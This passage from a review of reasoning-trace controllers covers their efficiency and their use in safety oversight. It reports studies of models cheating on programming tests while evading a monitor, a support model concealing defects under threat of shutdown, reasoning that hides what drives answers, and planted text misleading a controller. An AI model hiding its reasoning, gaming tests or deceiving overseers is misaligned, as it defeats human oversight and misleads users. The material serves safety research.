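| Qwen3-14B, GPQA Diamond | 95.8 s | 33.3 s | 65% | 62% |

The percentage of time saved is close to the percentage of tokens saved, so the controller's pauses added little delay. With a second GPU for the controller, MetaCtrl reduced latency by 42.6% to 70.8%, no better than on one GPU. The timings are somewhat noisy. Qwen3-8B took 43.0 seconds on AMC when the controller had the most memory and 37.3 seconds when it had the least, but this difference is small compared with the overall saving.

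Training MetaCtrl also takes computation. One pass over its training problems produces 60,000 traces, or 90 million tokens at about 1,500 tokens per trace. MetaCtrl saved about 1,200 tokens per problem on MATH-500 with the 7-billion-parameter reasoner, so it would need about 75,000 such problems to save as many tokens as one pass uses. This estimate excludes the computation for updating its weights. A busy service would handle that many problems quickly, but a research project might never do so.

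If a controller saves tokens but lowers accuracy, its worth depends on the value of a right answer. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, ACTS saved 2,026 tokens per problem and lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. It lost one right answer for every 50 problems, or about 100,000 tokens saved. At $1 per million tokens, that would save 10 cents per lost answer. With the 7-billion-parameter reasoner, it saved only about 33,000 tokens per lost answer. Such a tradeoff could suit a service that answers casual questions, but hardly one where mistakes are expensive.

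### How much small reasoners reveal about the strongest models

ACTS and MetaCtrl were developed on open reasoners that are far weaker than today's leading models. Xia and colleagues tested none above 8 billion parameters. Within that range, ACTS helped less as the reasoner improved:

| Reasoner | Average accuracy alone | With ACTS | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 47.1% | 52.1% | +5.0 |
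| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | 65.1% | 66.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 76.1% | −1.7 |

This matches the arithmetic of false alarms, since a better reasoner leaves fewer failures to repair and more right answers to spoil. On three mathematics benchmarks with another 8-billion-parameter reasoner, from Nvidia's Nemotron family, ACTS changed accuracy by +0.6, −1.4 and −2.5 points and used 18% to 20% fewer tokens. MetaCtrl is a partial exception, since it raised Qwen3-14B's average by 3.1 points but left a 32-billion-parameter reasoner's unchanged. Three reasoners are too few to extrapolate from, but these results give no reason to expect the accuracy gains to carry over to a much stronger model.

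Some tests use stronger models, but most of them involve a different kind of control. Ma and colleagues used "Claude-4.5" for their tree search, but their cap on the length of each generation left little chance of overthinking. Their two sets of MATH results also conflict at smaller budgets. With four calls, CoT²-Meta scores 86.5% in one set and 62.4% in the other. Three runs of the 92.8% result had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, but repeating a run can't reveal a mistake in its setup.

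Scoville and colleagues tested their structured guidance on recent commercial models, but the models received most of it before they began reasoning. The comparison of continuing with restarting, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, is closer to a test of control during reasoning, but it covers only two actions at a few points in the budget. Both are better evidence about recent models than any result with a 7-billion-parameter reasoner. Neither shows how these models respond to a controller that interrupts them every few paragraphs, which the main commercial interfaces don't allow.

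The benchmarks limit what a test on a strong model could show. In Xia and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B scored 97.2% on MATH-500 without a controller, so a controller could correct at most 14 answers and might spoil some of the other 486. AIME 2024 has too few problems, and its questions have been public for more than two years. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning often did much worse on AIME 2025, which suggests that developers had fitted their methods to the 2024 contest.

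A more informative test would use several hundred new problems that the model solves about half the time, because the controller could then either raise or lower the success rate. For the strongest models, such problems are more likely to come from long programming or research tasks than from school competitions. A single attempt at such a task can take hours, so the repeated runs needed for a fair test would take far more compute than any of the experiments on small reasoning models.

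## What a controller can and cannot do for safety oversight

Most of the controllers described so far are designed to raise accuracy or save tokens. A controller could also improve safety by stopping a reasoner before it gives harmful advice, cheats on a task or takes an action it shouldn't, but that would require a different training target. MetaCtrl was trained to get a reasoner to correct answers sooner, and nothing in its reward would teach it to interrupt a harmful plan that was on track to succeed.

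For safety oversight, a separate controller has practical advantages over a reasoner that restrains itself. The developer can log every decision next to the text that prompted it, test the controller on old traces, and replace it without retraining the reasoner. If the controller is a fixed rule, people can also read it. Because the controller acts during reasoning, it can stop a harmful course before the model answers or acts.

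Safety researchers usually call a component that reads traces for signs of misbehaviour a monitor, whether or not it can intervene. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by about forty researchers, argues that models that reason in human language offer a rare chance to detect an intention to misbehave. It also concedes that monitors miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may not last. OpenAI treats trace monitoring as one layer of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review.

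*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that monitoring a reasoning trace can fail. The trace may lack information the monitor needs, it may contain that information in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear trace. A better controller can fix only the third problem.

### Behavior Cue Reasoning

Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, tried to make traces easier to oversee by training the reasoner to write a special marker, or cue, just before certain behaviours. An "answer" cue introduces the working answer, the one the reasoner would give if it had to stop at that point. The reasoner then writes either a "continue" cue and reasons further, or a "stop" cue and ends the trace. The first answer cue appears at the start of the trace, so the first working answer is a guess.

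An outside controller can find the cues with a simple text search, and it can also write them. If the reasoner is about to stop, the controller can replace "stop" with "continue", and the reasoner should carry on.

To build the training data, Cui and colleagues cut ordinary traces off after each step, added a sentence saying that time had run out, and recorded the model's answer. They inserted these answers into the traces wherever the answer changed, and trained the reasoner to reproduce the edited traces. Prompting and reinforcement learning had both failed, because an untrained model tends to repeat any answer already in its trace. In one test, an untrained model repeated the first answer 73% of the time, even though the reasoning in the trace had already reached a second one.

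The tests used two reasoners on AIME 2025 and two simulated tasks. Cookingworld is a text game about preparing a meal, and Hazardworld is a grid where an agent collects objects while obeying a rule such as "avoid water". The Hazardworld score is the average reward, counting zero for any run that breaks the rule too often. Cui and colleagues also swapped about 100 cues of each kind for the opposite one, to see whether the reasoner obeyed:

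| Reasoner and measure | AIME 2025 | Cookingworld | Hazardworld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 62.5% | 53.3% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with cues | 69.2% | 56.7% | 2.4 |
| Obeyed a forced "continue" | 30.9% | 84.0% | 97.0% |
| Obeyed a forced "stop" | 100% | 55.0% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, original | 54.4% | 36.6% | 1.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B with cues | 56.7% | 46.7% | 1.3 |
| Obeyed a forced "continue" | 34.4% | 75.5% | 87.0% |
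| Obeyed a forced "stop" | 100% | 63.5% | 98.0% |

The cues did not reduce performance, although the largest AIME gain was only two problems out of 30. On AIME, a controller could reliably end the reasoning but seldom extend it. Even when the models obeyed a forced "continue", Qwen3-8B never changed its answer and GLM-Z1-9B did so only 16% of the time. So in mathematics, the cue can cut short a bad line of reasoning but rarely makes the reasoner reconsider it. In Cookingworld, the reasoners almost never obeyed "stop" at the first working answer, but obeyed it more often later.

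For the efficiency test, the controller was another copy of Qwen3-8B, which had to choose "continue" or "stop" without reasoning first. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for stopping a successful trace at its eventual answer, and for stopping a failed trace anywhere, with a bonus of up to 0.2 for stopping early. Training collapsed when the controller had to decide after every paragraph, but it learned when it decided only at answer cues.

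A controller given the reasoning itself learned to predict where the reasoner would stop on its own and to stop it slightly earlier, which saved few tokens on failed traces. Cui and colleagues then removed the reasoning and gave the controller only the sequence of working answers and the number of lines between them. On AIME, this version saved up to 50% of the wasted tokens that a perfect controller could have saved. The result comes from a single training run on recorded traces.

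### Where language models failed to recognise danger

In the safety test, the controller had to decide whether a stretch of Hazardworld reasoning was leading to a safe or an unsafe action. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for this on up to 10 million tokens and measured its F1 score, which reaches 100% only if there are no misses and no false alarms. On traces with cues, F1 was 58% before training and 60% at the end, but it ranged from 12% to 66% in between. On ordinary traces it rose from 39% to 48%, and neither controller would be safe to rely on.

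Fixed rules, which Cui and colleagues derived from the outcomes of actions in training runs, did far better, classifying actions with an F1 of 99.54%. The software checked each working answer against these rules and stored the latest safe one. If the reasoner ended on an unsafe action, the software carried out the stored action instead, or did nothing if there was none. More than 80% of the traces that ended unsafely had contained a safe working answer earlier.

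The success rate rose from 46% to 96%, or from about 14 to 29 of the 30 test scenarios. The reasoner's average reward before deductions for broken rules fell from 4.64 to 3.99, so better compliance with the rules came with some loss of reward. After deductions, the average reward rose from 2.45 to 3.99.

The safety improvement probably comes mostly from the rules. Cui and colleagues compared this system with reasoners that had no safety controller, but not with one that used the same rules to block unsafe final actions. Blocking needs no cues and would also have prevented violations. The cues let the reasoner choose a substitute action without a fresh attempt. Hazardworld also has only a handful of moves, and a short program can check their consequences. Few rules of that kind exist for medical advice or a change to a large program, so a developer would have to rely on the sort of language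 model that failed here.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

The main objection to using a controller for safety oversight is that the model's written reasoning may not show what determines its answer. A model can reach an answer internally and then write reasoning that reads as if the question were still open. A controller that reads only the text would then miss what determined the answer.

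In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in two large reasoners, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They estimated the final answer from partial traces in three ways. They trained a probe, a small network, to predict the answer from the reasoner's hidden states. In forced answering, they cut the trace off and made the reasoner choose an answer. They also had a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and either name the answer the text had reached or reply that there wasn't one yet.

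On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were already accurate at the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference between the rates at which two methods gain accuracy over the trace. A value near zero means that the text reveals the answer as fast as the model arrives at it:

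| Reasoner and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is sharp for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, because about half of GPT-OSS-120B's gap remains on the hard questions.

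In 215 of 522 MMLU traces by DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe was above 90% immediately, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe's top answer was at first one that fits Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and the probe's answer changed along with the text.

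The reasoning that Boppana and colleagues call "performative" need not be deceptive, since people also check answers they are nearly sure of. Some of the gap between the monitor and the probe also comes from the monitor's instructions, which told it to withhold an answer until the text supported one, whereas the probe always had to give its best guess. Still, the results show that a controller that reads only text can be late to detect which answer the reasoner will give.

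The evidence is mixed on whether expressions of doubt can be trusted. According to the paper's abstract, backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost exclusively in traces where the probe's confidence shifts a lot. But in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, they made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise. They were less common in the confident traces but still occurred there, and they did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence.

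A controller with access to hidden states can use the early signal to stop the reasoning sooner. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and kept the same share of the accuracy. Behavior cues provide a similar signal in plain text by making the reasoner write its working answer from the first line. Neither method shows why the reasoner produces that answer, which is often more important for safety.

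### Reasons that stay out of a necessary trace

A common reply is that the objection applies only to easy tasks. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the steps have to be in the text, where a controller can read them. DeepSeek-R1's GPQA results fit this view.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested the reply directly. They gave models difficult classification tasks, such as choosing among 10 thyroid conditions from a patient's record. Then they removed one item from the record, for example the patient's sex, and sampled large numbers of traces with and without it. If p₁ is the rate of right answers with the item and p₀ the rate without it, the item must have influenced at least this share of the right answers:

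R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with the item and 40% without it. Then R is 0.2, so at least a fifth of the right answers depended on the item, and at least a fifth of the traces behind them should show this. The score is the share of traces that do, divided by R and capped at 1. To ensure that the trace was necessary, Bürger and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning.

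With Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these right answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its traces. Sex and age were also under-reported in a second medical task with 48 possible diagnoses.

Most of the influence of sex and the thyroxine field passed through the writing of the trace, rather than entering at the end when the model chose its answer. Bürger and colleagues tested this by taking traces written without the item and finding the point at which the answer had settled. They then inserted the item into the question while keeping the trace and its hidden states fixed. The answer moved only about 7% as much as in the full experiment for sex, and 14% as much for the thyroxine field. The item seems to have shifted the reasoning a little at many points without appearing as a reason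 at any of them.

A necessary trace can therefore contain the calculation and still omit a bias that shaped it. Bürger and colleagues expect better results when the behaviour requires many consecutive reasoning steps. That would probably include a complicated plan to sabotage a program, but not a slight preference for one kind of patient. They tested harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, partly because the measurements took about 5,000 hours of GPU time. A model could also get full marks on their score by calling every item influential.

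Their score is lenient in another respect, which makes the failures more convincing. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, showed that this kind of score is an upper bound. Let T be the share of affected answers that a monitor flags. Among the answers that a hint or other item really caused, the share that the monitor flags lies between:

(T + R − 1) / R and T / R

with limits of 0 and 1. If a hint raises the rate of some answer from 40% to 80%, R is 0.5. A monitor that flags 60% of those answers could be catching anywhere from 20% to 100% of the ones the hint caused. A high score may therefore mean little. A score near zero, like those for sex and the thyroxine field, leaves no room for a better interpretation.

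The reply also assumes that models will keep needing the trace. TNW (2026) reported in September that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, the model can do much more without written reasoning and has more control over what it writes. The post quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* says the company is also preparing for the loss of readable traces.

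Some experimental models reason in hidden states instead of written steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that such reasoning isn't necessarily harder to monitor, and that the difficulty depends on the task and the monitor. But a controller that works by pausing the model and editing its written reasoning couldn't steer these models, because there would be no text to edit.

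### Steering a reasoner and training on its traces

Steering a frozen reasoner can't teach it to hide anything, but it can affect which traces get through. Suppose 10% of a reasoner's traces contain a plan to cheat, and nine in ten of those state the plan openly. A controller restarts the reasoner whenever it reads such a plan. Out of every 100 fresh attempts, it rejects nine and lets 91 through, one of which contains a hidden plan. Cheating falls from 10% to about 1.1%, but the controller can't detect any of the cheating that remains. These proportions stay the same however long the system runs.

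A reasoner can learn to hide its cheating if the developer trains it on the traces that got through the controller, or rewards it for not setting off the controller. Training then reinforces hidden cheating as much as honest work, or more if cheating also scores better on the task. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass the visible tests for programming problems while avoiding detection by a monitor. It ended up cheating in 86.3% of its programs, and the monitor flagged only 1.4% of the cheats.

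Indirect pressure can also lead a model to disguise its reasoning. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues reproduced a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects. Its training documents also described a monitor and the threat of shutdown if the model's reasoning revealed the concealment. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, yet the model denied defects in 55.6% of cases where there was one, and a monitor recognised only 39.5% of these denials. Including descriptions of a controller in the reasoner's training data could carry a similar risk.

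Training for shorter traces has a milder effect. Anwar and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for brevity and had another model rate its traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. On GPQA Diamond, the combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. ACTS and MetaCtrl also shorten traces, but their tests didn't measure whether a monitor could still follow the text. Shorter traces aren't always harder to monitor, however. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, but found that DiffusionGemma, despite its shorter traces, was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model.

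Systems that train the reasoner and the controller together, or train the reasoner on interventions, are riskier. Behavior Cue Reasoning falls in between because it changes the reasoner's weights, but only trains the reasoner to copy its own working answers and doesn't reward it for satisfying a monitor.

### Training for traces that are easier to monitor

If training can make traces less informative, it can also make them more so. Anwar and colleagues avoided rewarding the approval of a monitor, since that would give the model something specific to evade. Instead they rewarded traces that carry information about the output. For a question x, a trace z and an output o, the reward is:

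r = [log π(o | x, z) − log mean π(o | x, zₖ)] / length(o)

π is the probability that the model gives to the output, and the mean covers all the traces zₖ sampled for the same question. Suppose there are two traces, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other. The mean is 0.5, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47. If the output is equally likely after both, the trace carries no information about it and the reward is zero.

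A model could exploit this reward by inventing a private code, such as using an innocent phrase to mean "cheat". Anwar and colleagues therefore penalised the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace. They also capped the reward for traces that were already informative, so that training concentrated on the rest.

On the programming problems, cheating fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the monitor flagged 37.4% of the remaining cheats instead of 1.4%. Undetected cheats therefore fell from about 85% of all programs to 17%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer traces raised detection to only 3.9%, so length doesn't explain the result. In the customer-support model, false denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the rest. For the model trained to be brief, the method recovered 56% of the lost quality on GPQA Diamond and kept 80% of the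 token savings.

A model that still cheats undetected in a sixth of its programs is far from safe. It is also unclear how long the benefit would last under further training, or whether the model could still disguise its reasoning when it had an incentive to. Anwar and colleagues note that Gemini 4 Argon usually writes out its reasoning but can omit information when instructed to.

Fu and colleagues tried three training methods, giving models questions with an added hint or pressure, such as an incentive to deceive. One method, reinforcement learning, used a monitor's judgement as a reward. The model earned 4 points if its answer followed the pressure and it disclosed this in its trace. It lost 2 points if only one of these was true, and earned nothing if neither was.

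Across three models, three monitors and three training methods, the usual monitoring score rose in all 27 combinations, and a stricter version based on the lower bound rose in 26. The gains varied greatly. With reinforcement learning, Mistral Small 3.2 improved from 45.8 to 76.3 on a 100-point scale under one monitor, while Qwen3.5-9B improved by 0.8 to 5.8 points. Fu and colleagues caution that traces with higher scores aren't necessarily more faithful, and they didn't test models that were trying to avoid detection.

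Their reward gives an openly deceptive answer 4 points and an honest one nothing, so the training favours candid misbehaviour over good behaviour. One test prompt concerned a VPN app that secretly collects its users' data. The original model's trace contained a refusal to deceive users, but its answer still advertised the app's privacy. After reinforcement learning, the answer was the same, but the trace included the statement that the instruction "overrides the ethical implications of the deception". A controller could catch the second model much more easily, but users would be no better off without one.

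A more radical approach is to give the model less room for hidden reasoning. In *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026) added exits at intermediate layers and rewarded the model for using as few layers per token as possible. In theory, the model would then have to put difficult reasoning into the text. In Qwen3-4B, the average share of layers used fell only from 98% to about 95%, and Pavlova and colleagues have not yet tested whether the method makes the traces easier to monitor.

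### How the controller itself can fail

Even if the trace is informative, the controller may make the same mistakes as the reasoner. Suppose a reasoner proposes 100 harmful actions and the controller misses 20% of harmful actions in general. If their errors are unrelated, 20 get through. If half of the 100 look harmless to both models for the same reason, those 50 all get through, along with 10 of the others. The controller that failed in Hazardworld had the same base model as one of the reasoners. That may have contributed to the failure, but the controller also had to answer without reasoning, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. Choosing a controller from another developer should help somewhat, but it doesn't guarantee that the errors will be unrelated, since 17 of the 20 models that Cacioli tested were misled by the same six questions.

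A controller that reads text can also be misled by instructions in that text. An agent might open a web page containing the sentence "the safety review of this task is complete" and copy it into its trace, where the controller reads it as evidence. Qian and colleagues tested SOMA on mathematics and science problems that contained no such planted text. The damage depends on what the controller can do. Because SOMA's interventions are fixed, a planted sentence could trigger or suppress a takeover but could not add a new instruction. A controller that composes its own advice, as Meta-R1's does, could pass a planted instruction on to the reasoner and give it more authority.

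In Behavior Cue Reasoning, the controller sees only working answers and line counts. This compressed view gives an attacker far fewer ways to influence the controller, but it also removes most of the evidence a safety controller would need. Running one controller on the compressed view and another on the full reasoning may be a reasonable compromise.

Rules can be wrong even when the controller applies them perfectly. While adapting Hazardworld, Cui and colleagues found that the original program did not enforce its safety rules correctly. One rule required the agent to keep a minimum distance from a hazard, but the program recorded a violation only when the agent stepped onto the hazard, so minimum distances of one and two squares had the same effect. Another rule should have expired after a certain event but never did, because the code compared two values where it should have changed one.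 A controller that learned from the recorded outcomes would have learned these mistakes and still scored well on a test that contained them.

Rules in plain language leave more room for error. Qian and colleagues warn that a badly written statement or a poorly chosen threshold could systematically suppress valid answers, and even SOMA's carefully written statement about unanswerable questions increased false refusals. Qian and colleagues also suggest that the same method could detect when a reasoner starts to comply with a forbidden request, but they haven't tested this. A statement such as "the reasoning discusses how to make a poison" would also be true of a trace in which the model works out how to refuse the request or how to treat a patient.

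Interventions can also mislead someone who later reads the trace for signs of bad intent. ACTS adds phrases that look like the reasoner's own writing, so the reader could attribute the controller's words to the reasoner. The log should mark which component wrote each passage. SOMA avoids part of this problem by removing its reminders before the fast model reads the trace.

Using an outside service as the controller creates a privacy risk. SOMA sends the question and the reasoning to the company that hosts its fast model, and a trace about a patient or a legal dispute may contain details that never appear in the final answer. Running an open model locally would avoid this risk. It would also help keep the developer's threshold calibrated, because a hosted model can change between versions while the threshold stays the same.

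Users may not know that a controller exists. Cui and colleagues point out that a platform could insert cues into a hidden trace to steer the reasoning for its own purposes, such as favouring a product, and the answer would show no sign of this. The developer's log would record the intervention, but users could not see the log.
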